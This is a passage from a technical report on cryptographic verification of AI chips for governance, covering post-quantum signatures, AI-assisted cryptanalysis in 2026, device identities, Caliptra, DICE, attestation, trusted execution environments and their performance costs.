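These sizes can rule a scheme out for small radio devices. Preuß Mattsson, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, says that ML-DSA is too large for the most constrained ones. AI data centres have ample storage. If 10,000 chips each signed one record a minute for 30 days, the 432 million signatures would take up 28 gigabytes with Ed25519, 2 terabytes with ML-DSA-87 and 13 terabytes with SLH-DSA-256s. Speed is more of a problem, because one SLH-DSA signature takes between about 100,000 and a few million hash calculations, which is a lot for a small security chip. The chip could instead collect an hour's records in a Merkle tree and sign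 only the root.

### Attacks found with AI in 2026

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, had survived two rounds of NIST's review over two years as a candidate for an additional standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack than any previously known, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The model found a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice that earlier work had proved would allow an attack.

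The attack cut the work of recovering a private key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code has an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026). The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the method does not work on ML-DSA. But HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security, which removes much of the reason for using it. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, though they had known of the attack since June, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. No product used HAWK, but a manufacturer that had built it into a chip early in 2026 could not have withdrawn it so easily.

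On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattices, these with results relevant to the standards. One gives a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. Its running time grows far more slowly with key size than that of earlier methods, but at the sizes in use it is slower than known attacks. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that the algorithm falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. Panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind the standards. He told ITPro, in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough.

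The result leaves ML-DSA unbroken but weakens the usual response to a better attack, which is to lengthen the keys. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel concluded that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less quantum security than cryptographers had believed, and it expects the attack to improve soon. Anthropic says in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices and that the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on 3 December. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

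The older algorithms may have the more urgent problem. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies named no affected system in their joint statement and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that it does not know the details but understands that the advance needs no quantum computer. It assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. Its list of weaker choices includes P-256, a common curve for ECDSA, along with 2,048-bit RSA and Curve25519, on which Ed25519 is based.

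Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Several cryptographers suspect that P-256 is the affected system, but nobody has confirmed it. One told CNA, in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, that the browser makers' moves do not imply a practical break today. A threat limited to rich states and valuable keys might matter far more for AI verification than for most websites, because the parties to verification are states and a single key may sign the firmware of millions of chips.

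The public record for factoring gives little reason to worry about RSA. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, using Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual formula for the best published method. This estimate does not cover unpublished methods.

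### Two signatures on one record

Since any one scheme might fail, a chip can sign each record twice, with algorithms from different families. The panel recommends such combinations, which cryptographers call hybrids. The verifier must accept a record only if both signatures are valid. If either one were enough, a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme.

Some cryptographers think ML-DSA is safe enough to use alone. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a June defence of this view, which was that no known attack exploits the lattice structure at the sizes in use. That is still true after the November results, but a chip's designer has to worry about attacks discovered over the following decade.

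The best pair depends on how long the record has to last. Ed25519 with ML-DSA-87 takes 4,691 bytes and guards against a sudden failure of lattice cryptography, but once a large quantum computer exists, only the lattice signature still protects the record. ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s takes 34,419 bytes but keeps two independent defences even then, so it seems the better choice for treaty records. For the manufacturer's key that checks firmware, SLH-DSA alone looks attractive because the public key is tiny and the chip checks a signature only at start-up. Neither pair helps if a thief copies both private keys from the chip.

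### Algorithms that can be replaced

Designers can also plan to replace the algorithm, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) treats as a task for hardware and firmware as well as software. The chip needs spare capacity for this, and the NSA's advice includes providing enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A circuit that can do only elliptic-curve arithmetic cannot later run ML-DSA.

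The start-up check needs its own backup signature scheme. A manufacturer could store the hashes of two public keys from different families in permanent memory, and build in checking code for both. If one scheme weakens, an update signed with the other key can blow a fuse that permanently disables the weak one. The weak scheme must be disabled because a forger could otherwise keep exploiting it. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA likewise warned against leaving old settings switched on after an upgrade.

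### Protecting records that already exist

Replacing the algorithm in a chip does not protect the records it has already signed. To preserve those records, their keeper has to show that they existed before anyone could forge them. The keeper could have each one signed again with a newer algorithm, but it takes less work to put all the records and their signatures into a Merkle tree and timestamp the 32-byte root. For the 432 million records in the example above, anyone could later use 29 hashes, or 928 bytes, to prove that a particular record was in the tree.

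A timestamp usually comes from a service that signs the root together with the date, so the service needs a signature scheme that will last. Two rival states could avoid relying on a service by exchanging roots every month and each keeping a copy. Neither could then add a forged record to an earlier month, even if it had since broken the chip's key. They would not have to show each other the records until a dispute arose.

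They would have to do this routinely, because they might get no warning. A state that learned to forge signatures would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the December announcements did not name the weakened system. If the states exchange roots every month, a secret break puts in doubt only the records made after the last exchange before the break. The hash function can weaken too, so the keeper has to hash the complete records again with a newer function before that happens. Hashing only the old root would not be enough, since a forger who could find matching hashes under the old function might swap a record without changing that root.

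## Giving each machine its own key and identity

A machine's signature is useful to a verifier only if the verifier knows which machine holds the private key. For an AI chip, the manufacturer links the key to the machine at the factory. The chip receives or creates a secret number, and the manufacturer signs a key certificate for the resulting public key. The chip then passes through dealers and warehouses to a data centre, where it may have to prove its identity for years.

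### The device secret

Chips of the same model share a design, so each needs something unique. In many recent designs this is a random number called the device secret, from which the chip calculates its keys every time it starts. Because the chip uses the secret in place of fresh random bits, it gets the same key pairs each time. Anyone who has copied the secret can calculate the same private keys on an ordinary computer.

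CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source security block for data-centre chips, lets manufacturers create the secret in three ways. In the first, the chip's own random number generator produces the secret, and factory equipment burns it into fuses, tiny links that blow permanently. No person or outside machine needs to see the secret. But a dishonest designer could rig the generator to choose from only a million values and later try them all, and tests of its output would probably not reveal this.

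In the second method, a machine outside the chip generates the number and sends it to the chip. This machine is often a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores and uses keys. It must hold the secret at least briefly, so whoever controls it or taps the connection could keep a copy. The third method mixes a number from the chip with one from the factory. A thief then needs both, and a rigged generator on the chip is harmless as long as the factory's number stays secret.

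Someone with a laboratory could also open the chip and read the fuses. Caliptra therefore encrypts the secret stored there and builds the decryption key into the circuitry. A factory worker who records the fuse values would also need that key to recover the secret, but the chip's designers know it.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the secret. When a memory cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Microscopic differences between each cell's transistors make most cells favour the same value every time. The chip reads thousands of cells at start-up and calculates its secret from the pattern. Axiado, which sells security chips for servers, uses a PUF in its version of Caliptra.

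Some cells don't always give the same reading, so the chip has to correct errors. Suppose it uses three cells for each bit, and they first read 1, 0, 1. The chip stores a note that the second cell differs from the first and the third matches it. If the cells later read 1, 0, 0, the chip uses the note to turn them into three votes on the first cell's original value, which are 1, 1 and 0. The majority is 1, as before. The note alone doesn't reveal whether the bit is 0 or 1.

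If a chip uses a PUF, a thief can't find its secret in the fuses while the chip is off. But if the manufacturer leaves itself a way to read the cells during testing, it can record every chip's secret. "Unclonable" means that nobody can build a second chip with the same microscopic differences, but anyone who has a recorded secret can still use it on another computer.

### Walking the certificate chain

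Once a Caliptra chip has its secret, it calculates its first key pair and sends out a request containing the public key. An HSM on the manufacturer's production line signs a certificate for that key. The certificate lasts as long as the chip, with an expiry date at the end of 9999. Caliptra's certificates carry two signatures, one made with ECDSA and one with ML-DSA-87.

Manufacturers generally keep their most valuable key, the root key, off the production line. They use it to certify a few intermediate keys, then lock it away and use the intermediate keys to sign each machine's certificate. The verifier therefore receives a chain of certificates and uses the key in each one to check the signature on the next.

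NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes such a chain for BlueField-3, a network card for servers that has its own processors and firmware.

| Certificates | When they are made | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Before production, as part of the card's software image | The maker's root and intermediate keys |
| L4 | During production, then kept in write-protected memory | A key for the individual card |
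| L5 | At each start-up | A new key, with a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware |
| L6 | At each start-up | The key that signs the card's measurements, with a hash of the runtime firmware |

A measurement is a hash of the firmware, software or settings on a machine. To check the card, a verifier goes through these steps.

1. Ask the card for its chain, which it sends in full.
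2. Compare L1 with a copy of Nvidia's root certificate from another source. Without this step, anyone could invent six certificates that fit together perfectly.
3. Use the key in L1 to check the signature on L2, the key in L2 to check L3, and so on down to L6.
4. Make sure that Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates.
5. Compare the hashes in L5 and L6 with the ones Nvidia publishes for its firmware. Nvidia signs the published values under a separate chain of three certificates, according to NVIDIA's *COSE Validation*.
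6. Send the card a fresh random challenge, and check the signature on its answer with the key in L6.

The last step matters because certificates are not secret, and anyone who has seen the chain can send it again.

All of this depends on a root of trust, which is whatever the verifier has to assume is trustworthy. Here it includes Nvidia's root key and the permanent circuits and code that start the card.

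### Why changed firmware gets a different key

The card could use its L4 key for everything, but then any firmware it loaded could use that key too. An owner could install altered firmware that signs the hash of the official version, and the signature would pass the check.

A standard called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, prevents this by giving each piece of firmware a key that depends on its own hash. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the procedure. When the chip starts, trusted start-up code calculates

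HMAC(device secret, hash of the first firmware)

HMAC is also used in deterministic signing, and nobody can feasibly recover the device secret from its output. The start-up code then blocks access to the secret until the next restart, erases any traces of it from memory, and gives the firmware only the HMAC output.

That output serves as the secret for the next stage. In Caliptra, the permanent code uses it to generate a key pair for the first firmware and signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the firmware's hash. The first firmware does the same for the runtime firmware, without passing on its own secret or private key. Each piece of firmware therefore starts with a certificate signed by an earlier stage and cannot change the hash in it.

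Suppose the owner of a BlueField-3 card changes one byte of the runtime firmware. The first firmware then calculates a different hash, which produces a different key pair and a different L6 certificate. The altered code cannot recover the old L6 key because it has no access to the secret used to derive it. Certificates L1 to L5 stay the same, so the verifier can still identify the card, and the new L6 shows that it is running unfamiliar firmware. A change to the first firmware would alter L5 as well.

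Legitimate updates also change the keys. A verifier that identified cards by their L6 keys would treat a card as new after every security patch, so it should use the L4 keys instead. Caliptra's keys also depend on whether debugging functions are open, so they change when an engineer unlocks those functions to look inside the chip.

In DICE, nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement, and the standard lets a manufacturer update this code through its own secure process. Such an update normally leaves the keys unchanged, so the verifier would not detect it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, accepts that users have to trust this code. It also warns that if approved firmware leaks its secret, an attacker can impersonate a chip running that firmware.

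Many servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a security chip separate from the processor (described in *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). The manufacturer installs a unique key pair in each TPM, which stores and signs measurements that other components send it. According to CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat a separate chip by inserting a device into its wiring. This attack is much harder when the root of trust is inside the processor.

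### Caliptra as a shared design

Caliptra is meant for that position. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established the project in 2022, according to Microsoft's post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). They publish the circuit design and firmware as well as the specification, so any company can build the block into a processor, AI chip or storage drive. The block has about 1.6 million logic gates, a tiny addition to an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. Anyone can contribute, but the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

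After the project's announcement, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the design in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centres. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" in October 2025 but gave no numbers. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) lists Caliptra among the open-source roots of trust that now ship in production. CHIPS Alliance's (2026) programme for an October conference lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia on Caliptra and related work, including a version 2.2. The design is clearly in use, but it is hard to say how many AI chips contain it.

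Rival companies and governments can all inspect an open design, and they will find mistakes in it. MacDonald and colleagues ran AI agents over Caliptra and two similar projects, and the maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. Some of the bugs are missing safeguards, which an attacker could exploit only with physical access or some other extra capability. Updates can fix the firmware, but not the permanent code or the circuits.

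Publishing the design also doesn't show that a given chip follows it. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip could include an open-source root of trust as a decoy, without connecting it to the functions it is supposed to control.

### Chip registries

A chip registry records which chips exist and who has them. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit organisation that would receive an identifier and other details for each new AI chip and keep track of its owner. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to be able to follow chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the locations and owners of random samples. Only a small share of chips would need tracking. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in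 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. A few companies dominate their supply, with Nvidia leading in design and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, in fabrication.

Chips generally have serial numbers already. According to nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the factory burns an identifier into each chip's fuses while testing the wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes many chips at once. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board. A cheat could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would mean opening the package and rebuilding the circuitry with an ion beam.

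This helps an inspector who is standing next to the chip. Over a network, a serial number shows very little, because any computer that knows the number can send it. A company that had illegally sold 1,000 chips could go on reporting their serial numbers for years. If the registry also lists a public key for each chip, the company has to answer 1,000 fresh challenges with 1,000 different private keys. (The buyer could still let the chips answer remotely, since a signature alone does not show where a chip is.)

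A single key for the whole batch would not achieve this, because the company could keep one chip and use it to answer for all 1,000. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) mentions that some earlier Android phones shared a key with others in their batch. This can protect privacy, since the key does not identify an individual phone. But governments want to identify individual AI chips, and separate keys let a verifier count the chips and trace a signed record to one of them. If a thief extracts one key, the verifier can reject that chip's signatures and still accept the rest.

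Someone could also tamper with the registry. Nacicankaya worries that an insider at TSMC might delete smuggled chips from its production records, and proposes that the company put its chip identifiers in a Merkle tree and publish the new root after each batch. If anyone later changed the records, they would no longer match the published root. Outsiders would not learn the identifiers, though TSMC would need to mix a random number into each entry because the identifiers follow a pattern. The root also cannot show that the original list was complete. Nacicankaya considers this worry contrived, because someone would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to hide them.

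Nvidia is building something similar for export controls. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during US government inspections and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small fraction of the millions in use, and Nvidia both makes the chips and runs the checks.

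### When the maker certifies a chip that does not exist

Whoever controls a manufacturer's certifying key can certify any public key. The manufacturer could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a new AI chip, and write software that imitates the chip. The laptop would then pass all six steps of the check above. It could also sign any hash the manufacturer chose, since no real firmware is involved.

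Phantom chips would undermine the accounting of computing time. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them to train a forbidden model. If the manufacturer supplies 2,000 phantom identities, software can sign records of harmless work in place of the missing chips. The verifier sees valid certificates and work records for all 10,000 chips and finds no gap.

An outsider on the production line could attempt a smaller version of this attack. CHIPS Alliance warns that with Caliptra 1.0, an attacker in the supply chain could send the manufacturer a certificate request for the attacker's own key and get back a genuine certificate. Caliptra 2.0 protects the requests against tampering, but the manufacturer still decides what to sign. CHIPS Alliance notes that manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep device identities trustworthy, because they use those identities to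 handle returned products and to sell confidential computing. Those reasons may matter less if the manufacturer's own government orders it to cheat.

One proposed response is to let customers add their own identities. BlueField-3 has extra slots for customers' certificate chains. CHIPS Alliance also describes a new specification, presented by engineers from Google and AMD. The chip generates a new key pair and sends a request that ties the pair to the chip's existing identity and measurements, and the customer then issues a certificate. Caliptra goes further and lets the owner program up to two extra 16-byte values into its fuses. The chip combines these with the device secret to derive a new key. Someone who copied only the factory's secret cannot calculate this key.

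The owner still has to be sure that the new key comes from the real chip. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker may already have the device secret, so it tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone when they first register a chip.

These features were designed for customers who distrust their suppliers, but in AI verification the customer is usually the prover. A company that wants phantom chips would certify them itself, so customer certificates help a regulator only if the regulator, or someone it trusts, issues them. Even then, a manufacturer that kept the device secret and an owner that knows the extra values could together recalculate the key.

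An independent certifier would fill that role. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips in a cluster could check each other for a separate certificate signed by the verifier, to detect chips outside the scheme. If every chip needed one certificate from its maker and another from an independent body, a phantom would need both too. The independent body would have to inspect each chip while it was connected only to the inspector's equipment. At one minute per chip, a million chips would take about 16,700 hours. That is a year's work for eight people, plus travel, and would cost far less than the chips.

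Auditors could also work at the factory and compare the number of certificates with the number of chips. If a factory produced 1,000,000 working chips and the manufacturer issued 1,020,000 certificates, 20,000 certificates have no matching chip. A careful cheat would keep the totals equal, for example by recording some working chips as scrap and registering nonexistent chips in their place. To catch this, auditors can pick registry entries at random and ask to see the chips. If one entry in 1,000 is fake, checking 3,000 entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

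Spot checks do not catch a manufacturer that has copied a real chip's secret, because the chip is present and still answers correctly. To rule out copying, auditors need to know how the factory created the secret and whether the circuits match the published design. Baker and colleagues suggest overseeing production and taking random chips apart layer by layer under a microscope, though they consider both technically ambitious. Harack and colleagues propose installing separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. If those devices held the signing keys, auditors would need to examine much simpler circuits than an AI chip's.

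## How a machine signs a statement about its own state

A key certificate links a private key to one machine, but a company can load almost any software onto a machine it owns. The regulator with the medical file therefore needs to know both which server it was and what software it was running. The server can provide both in an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and state.

### One attestation, step by step

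1. The verifier sends the machine a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The machine gathers its measurements.
3. A protected component signs the challenge and the measurements together, using a key that belongs to that machine.
4. The verifier checks the machine's key certificates and the signature on the statement.
5. The verifier makes sure that the statement contains the challenge it has just sent.
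6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should produce.

If the verifier skips the certificates, a company can sign the statement with a key it made on a laptop. If the verifier skips the signature, the company can edit the hashes. If the verifier skips the reference values, a machine with forbidden software will pass, because it will sign accurate hashes of that software and the signature will be valid. One signature must cover both the challenge and the measurements. Otherwise the company could combine a newly signed challenge with measurements the machine signed last month, before the company changed the machine's software.

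Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit of the system in which Meta runs AI models on WhatsApp messages. The server's attestation lacked a random value from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

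The phones also took the firmware's version number from the attestation, where old, compromised firmware could have written a false one. They should have read it from the certificate issued by AMD, the processor's manufacturer. AMD certifies a different key for each firmware version, so the certificate shows the real version. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed.

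### Secure boot and measured boot

At start-up, secure boot blocks software without a valid signature. With measured boot, each program instead hashes the next one, records the hash, and runs it whatever the hash is.

Secure boot limits what the machine can run but gives a remote verifier no evidence of what it ran. It also accepts anything with a valid signature, including an old version with a known flaw. Wisehart (2026) points out in *Remote Attestation* that measured boot can expose malicious drivers even when they carry a valid signature. Wisehart also calls measuring every step on every machine in an organisation a tremendous undertaking, because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes its firmware and operating systems.

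The record has to survive malicious software that starts later and would like to erase its own hash. A server's security chip, the TPM, keeps the record in registers that no program can overwrite. A program can only add to a register, and the TPM then calculates

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Suppose a register should contain the hashes of programs A and B, but the machine loaded a malicious program M between them. M can add any number of further hashes, but it cannot find one that returns the register to the value for A and B alone.

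Many machines use both methods. In Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the hardware checks Nvidia's signature on all firmware before running it and also measures what it loads, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). A TPM can also enforce a measurement by keeping a disk's decryption key locked until its registers contain the expected values.

### Keeping the owner out after start-up

An owner with full control of a server could start the approved software, obtain an attestation, and then change the program in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that prevents this by isolating code and data from the machine's owner.

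*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which isolates a whole virtual machine. Normally the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, can read and change everything inside them. In AMD's design, the memory controller encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects tampering. A small separate processor on the same chip manages the keys, measures the virtual machine and signs the attestation.

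It takes the measurement while loading the virtual machine into memory, one page at a time. For each page, it hashes the previous result together with a hash of the page's contents, its address and its permissions. The final value changes if anyone alters one byte, moves a page or loads the pages in a different order.

This launch measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small set of initial files, the start-up options and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything the virtual machine loads later, which usually includes the AI model, so a measured program has to check the rest. In a design from Cai and colleagues, one measured program verifies the data on the disk, and the program that runs the model checks the hash of the model's weights. The second program's source code has to be public, but the model can stay private.

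The WhatsApp system loaded a file of settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used one setting to make the protected machine load malicious code without changing the attestation. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain.

TEEs were designed for customers who distrust a cloud company. In AI verification, though, the company under inspection may both own the server and administer the software inside the TEE. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues point out in *ENCLAVEX* (2026) that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, can open a command line with full privileges inside a protected virtual machine. Encrypted memory does not prevent this, so a regulator should approve only software that does not allow such access.

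### From the machine's state to its outputs

So far the machine has signed a statement about itself, but the regulator wants a signature on the medical file. Using the same key for both would be dangerous, because if the software could have the attestation key sign any data, it could have it sign a false attestation. TPMs prevent this by letting the attestation key sign only statements the TPM itself produced.

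Instead, the software in the TEE makes a second key pair for outputs:

1. The software generates the pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It hashes the public key and asks the processor for an attestation that includes this hash.
3. The processor signs the hash along with the launch measurement.
4. From then on, the software signs each output with the new private key.

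AMD's attestation has a 64-byte field for data that the software supplies. A 32-byte hash of the public key and a 32-byte challenge together fill it exactly. To include more, the software can hash a longer document and put that hash in the field.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested this arrangement with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 GPU. When models answered questions about a shared document, making a new hardware attestation each time added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Using an output key that the hardware had attested once reduced this to 0.003% to 0.005%. Both delays are tiny compared with the two or three seconds a model took to answer, but the difference would matter more for a server that signs many small results.

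Hashing the model took longer, 58 to 65 seconds, but the software did it only once, at start-up. At that rate, hashing a 140-gigabyte model would take about nine minutes.

The attestation shows that the software supplied a particular hash, but not how it obtained the key. A program that accepted a key pair from the company would get an equally valid attestation, and the company could then sign anything on a laptop. So the regulator has to confirm from the source code that the program generates the key itself, never releases it, and signs only what the model produced. Asad and colleagues also warn that an attacker who exploits a bug before the software requests its attestation could make the software submit the attacker's key.

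### Processors, GPUs and the links between them

A typical AI server has one or two processors, which run the operating system, and eight GPUs, which do nearly all of the model's calculations. An attestation from the processor does not automatically cover the GPUs, so it could be valid even if a company had connected the processor to GPUs with altered firmware.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign their own attestations. According to Schambach and colleagues, software inside the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a challenge and receives a signed report. The software then checks the certificates and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) states that the user switches the GPU to its ready state only after these checks. In Meta's system, the virtual machine shuts down if any check fails.

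A remote verifier can rely on the virtual machine to do this, since the launch measurement identifies the program that does the checks. The verifier can also ask for the GPU's report. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the software includes that report in the data that the processor signs, which binds the GPU's report to the processor's. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, likewise combine the evidence and treat the processor as the anchor for the rest.

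The links need protection too, because someone who can change data on its way between two uncompromised chips can change the result. The processor and each GPU set up a shared secret key and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. The GPUs also exchange data directly over a fast connection called NVLink, which Hopper GPUs do not encrypt. Meta defends this partly on the grounds that NVLink is very fast and nobody currently sells equipment for tapping it. That may be enough to protect WhatsApp messages from thieves, but a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could build its own equipment.

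Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink. But on the B300, a Blackwell model, the evidence that a customer can check still does not cover the software that controls the switches between GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

Even a full set of genuine reports might come from different machines, because a company can forward a challenge to hardware elsewhere. *Proof of Cloud* addresses this by tying the processor's attestation to evidence from a TPM in the same physical server. But the infrastructure provider vouches for the TPM evidence, so the method helps less if that provider is the party under inspection.

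### Checking one record

Suppose the regulator sent the challenge 7c41… when the company's server started, and the server later produced the medical file. The company submits the file, the public half of the output key, the certificates and three signed documents. (All values are invented and shortened, and the server has only one GPU.)

| Document | Contents | Signed with |
|---|---|---|
| Processor attestation | Launch measurement 5e0d…, debugging off, supplied data f316… | The processor's attestation key |
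| GPU attestation | Challenge 7c41…, firmware measurement 88b2…, protected mode on | The GPU's attestation key |
| Output record | Model hash b27a…, file hash 0d6e…, record number 1,842 | The output key |

The supplied data, f316…, is a hash of the challenge, the public output key and the GPU attestation. The regulator checks the signatures in this order:

1. **The processor's certificates.** The regulator follows these from its own copy of the manufacturer's root key to this processor's key, and checks for revocations.
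2. **The processor attestation.** If the signature is valid, the regulator compares 5e0d… with the reference value for the approved software and confirms that debugging is off. It then hashes the challenge, the public output key and the GPU attestation, and should get f316….
3. **The GPU's certificates.** These lead from Nvidia's root key to the key of this GPU.
4. **The GPU attestation.** The regulator confirms that it contains the right challenge and that protected mode is on.
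5. **Nvidia's reference values.** Nvidia signs these as well. Once that signature passes, the regulator looks for 88b2… among them.
6. **The output record.** The regulator checks this signature with the public output key. It then hashes the medical file, which should give 0d6e…, and compares b27a… with the hash of the approved model.

A regulator who did only the last step would learn that somebody with the output key signed the file. The earlier steps connect that key to approved software on genuine hardware.

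The server can sign thousands of records under one attestation, and the regulator repeats only the last step for each. The record number helps the regulator notice missing or repeated records. The challenge proves that the attestation is recent, but the output key may stay in use for months, so the regulator can ask for a new attestation every hour. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU together, with no network delay. At that rate, hourly attestations would take about 28 seconds a day.

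### What the protection costs

Running work in a TEE, which the industry calls confidential computing, slows a server down. In published measurements on Nvidia's GPUs, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third of the server's output.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) report the largest throughput losses for the H100, a Hopper GPU, in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. They switched between three models on one GPU, so the server kept loading models over the encrypted link. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept one model loaded and found a smaller loss. Both papers state the loss as a share of the slower, protected throughput. The table below states it as a share of ordinary throughput, which makes the percentages smaller. Schambach and colleagues tested the H200, a later Hopper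 GPU, with different batch sizes (the number of requests the GPU handles together). Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most detailed results for Blackwell in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, taking turns | Throughput 31–41% lower |
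| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | Throughput 15% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | Throughput 17% lower |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batch sizes 1 to 64 | Time between tokens 74% longer at batch size 1, 35% longer at 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | Throughput 34–39% lower |
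| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Throughput less than 1% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once | Throughput 1.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model and load | Throughput about 3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a model of 41 billion parameters | Each step 13% longer |

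The GPUs calculate almost as fast as before, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, so the added delay lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Larger batches spread this delay over more requests, and software can avoid most of it by sending many instructions in one bundle.

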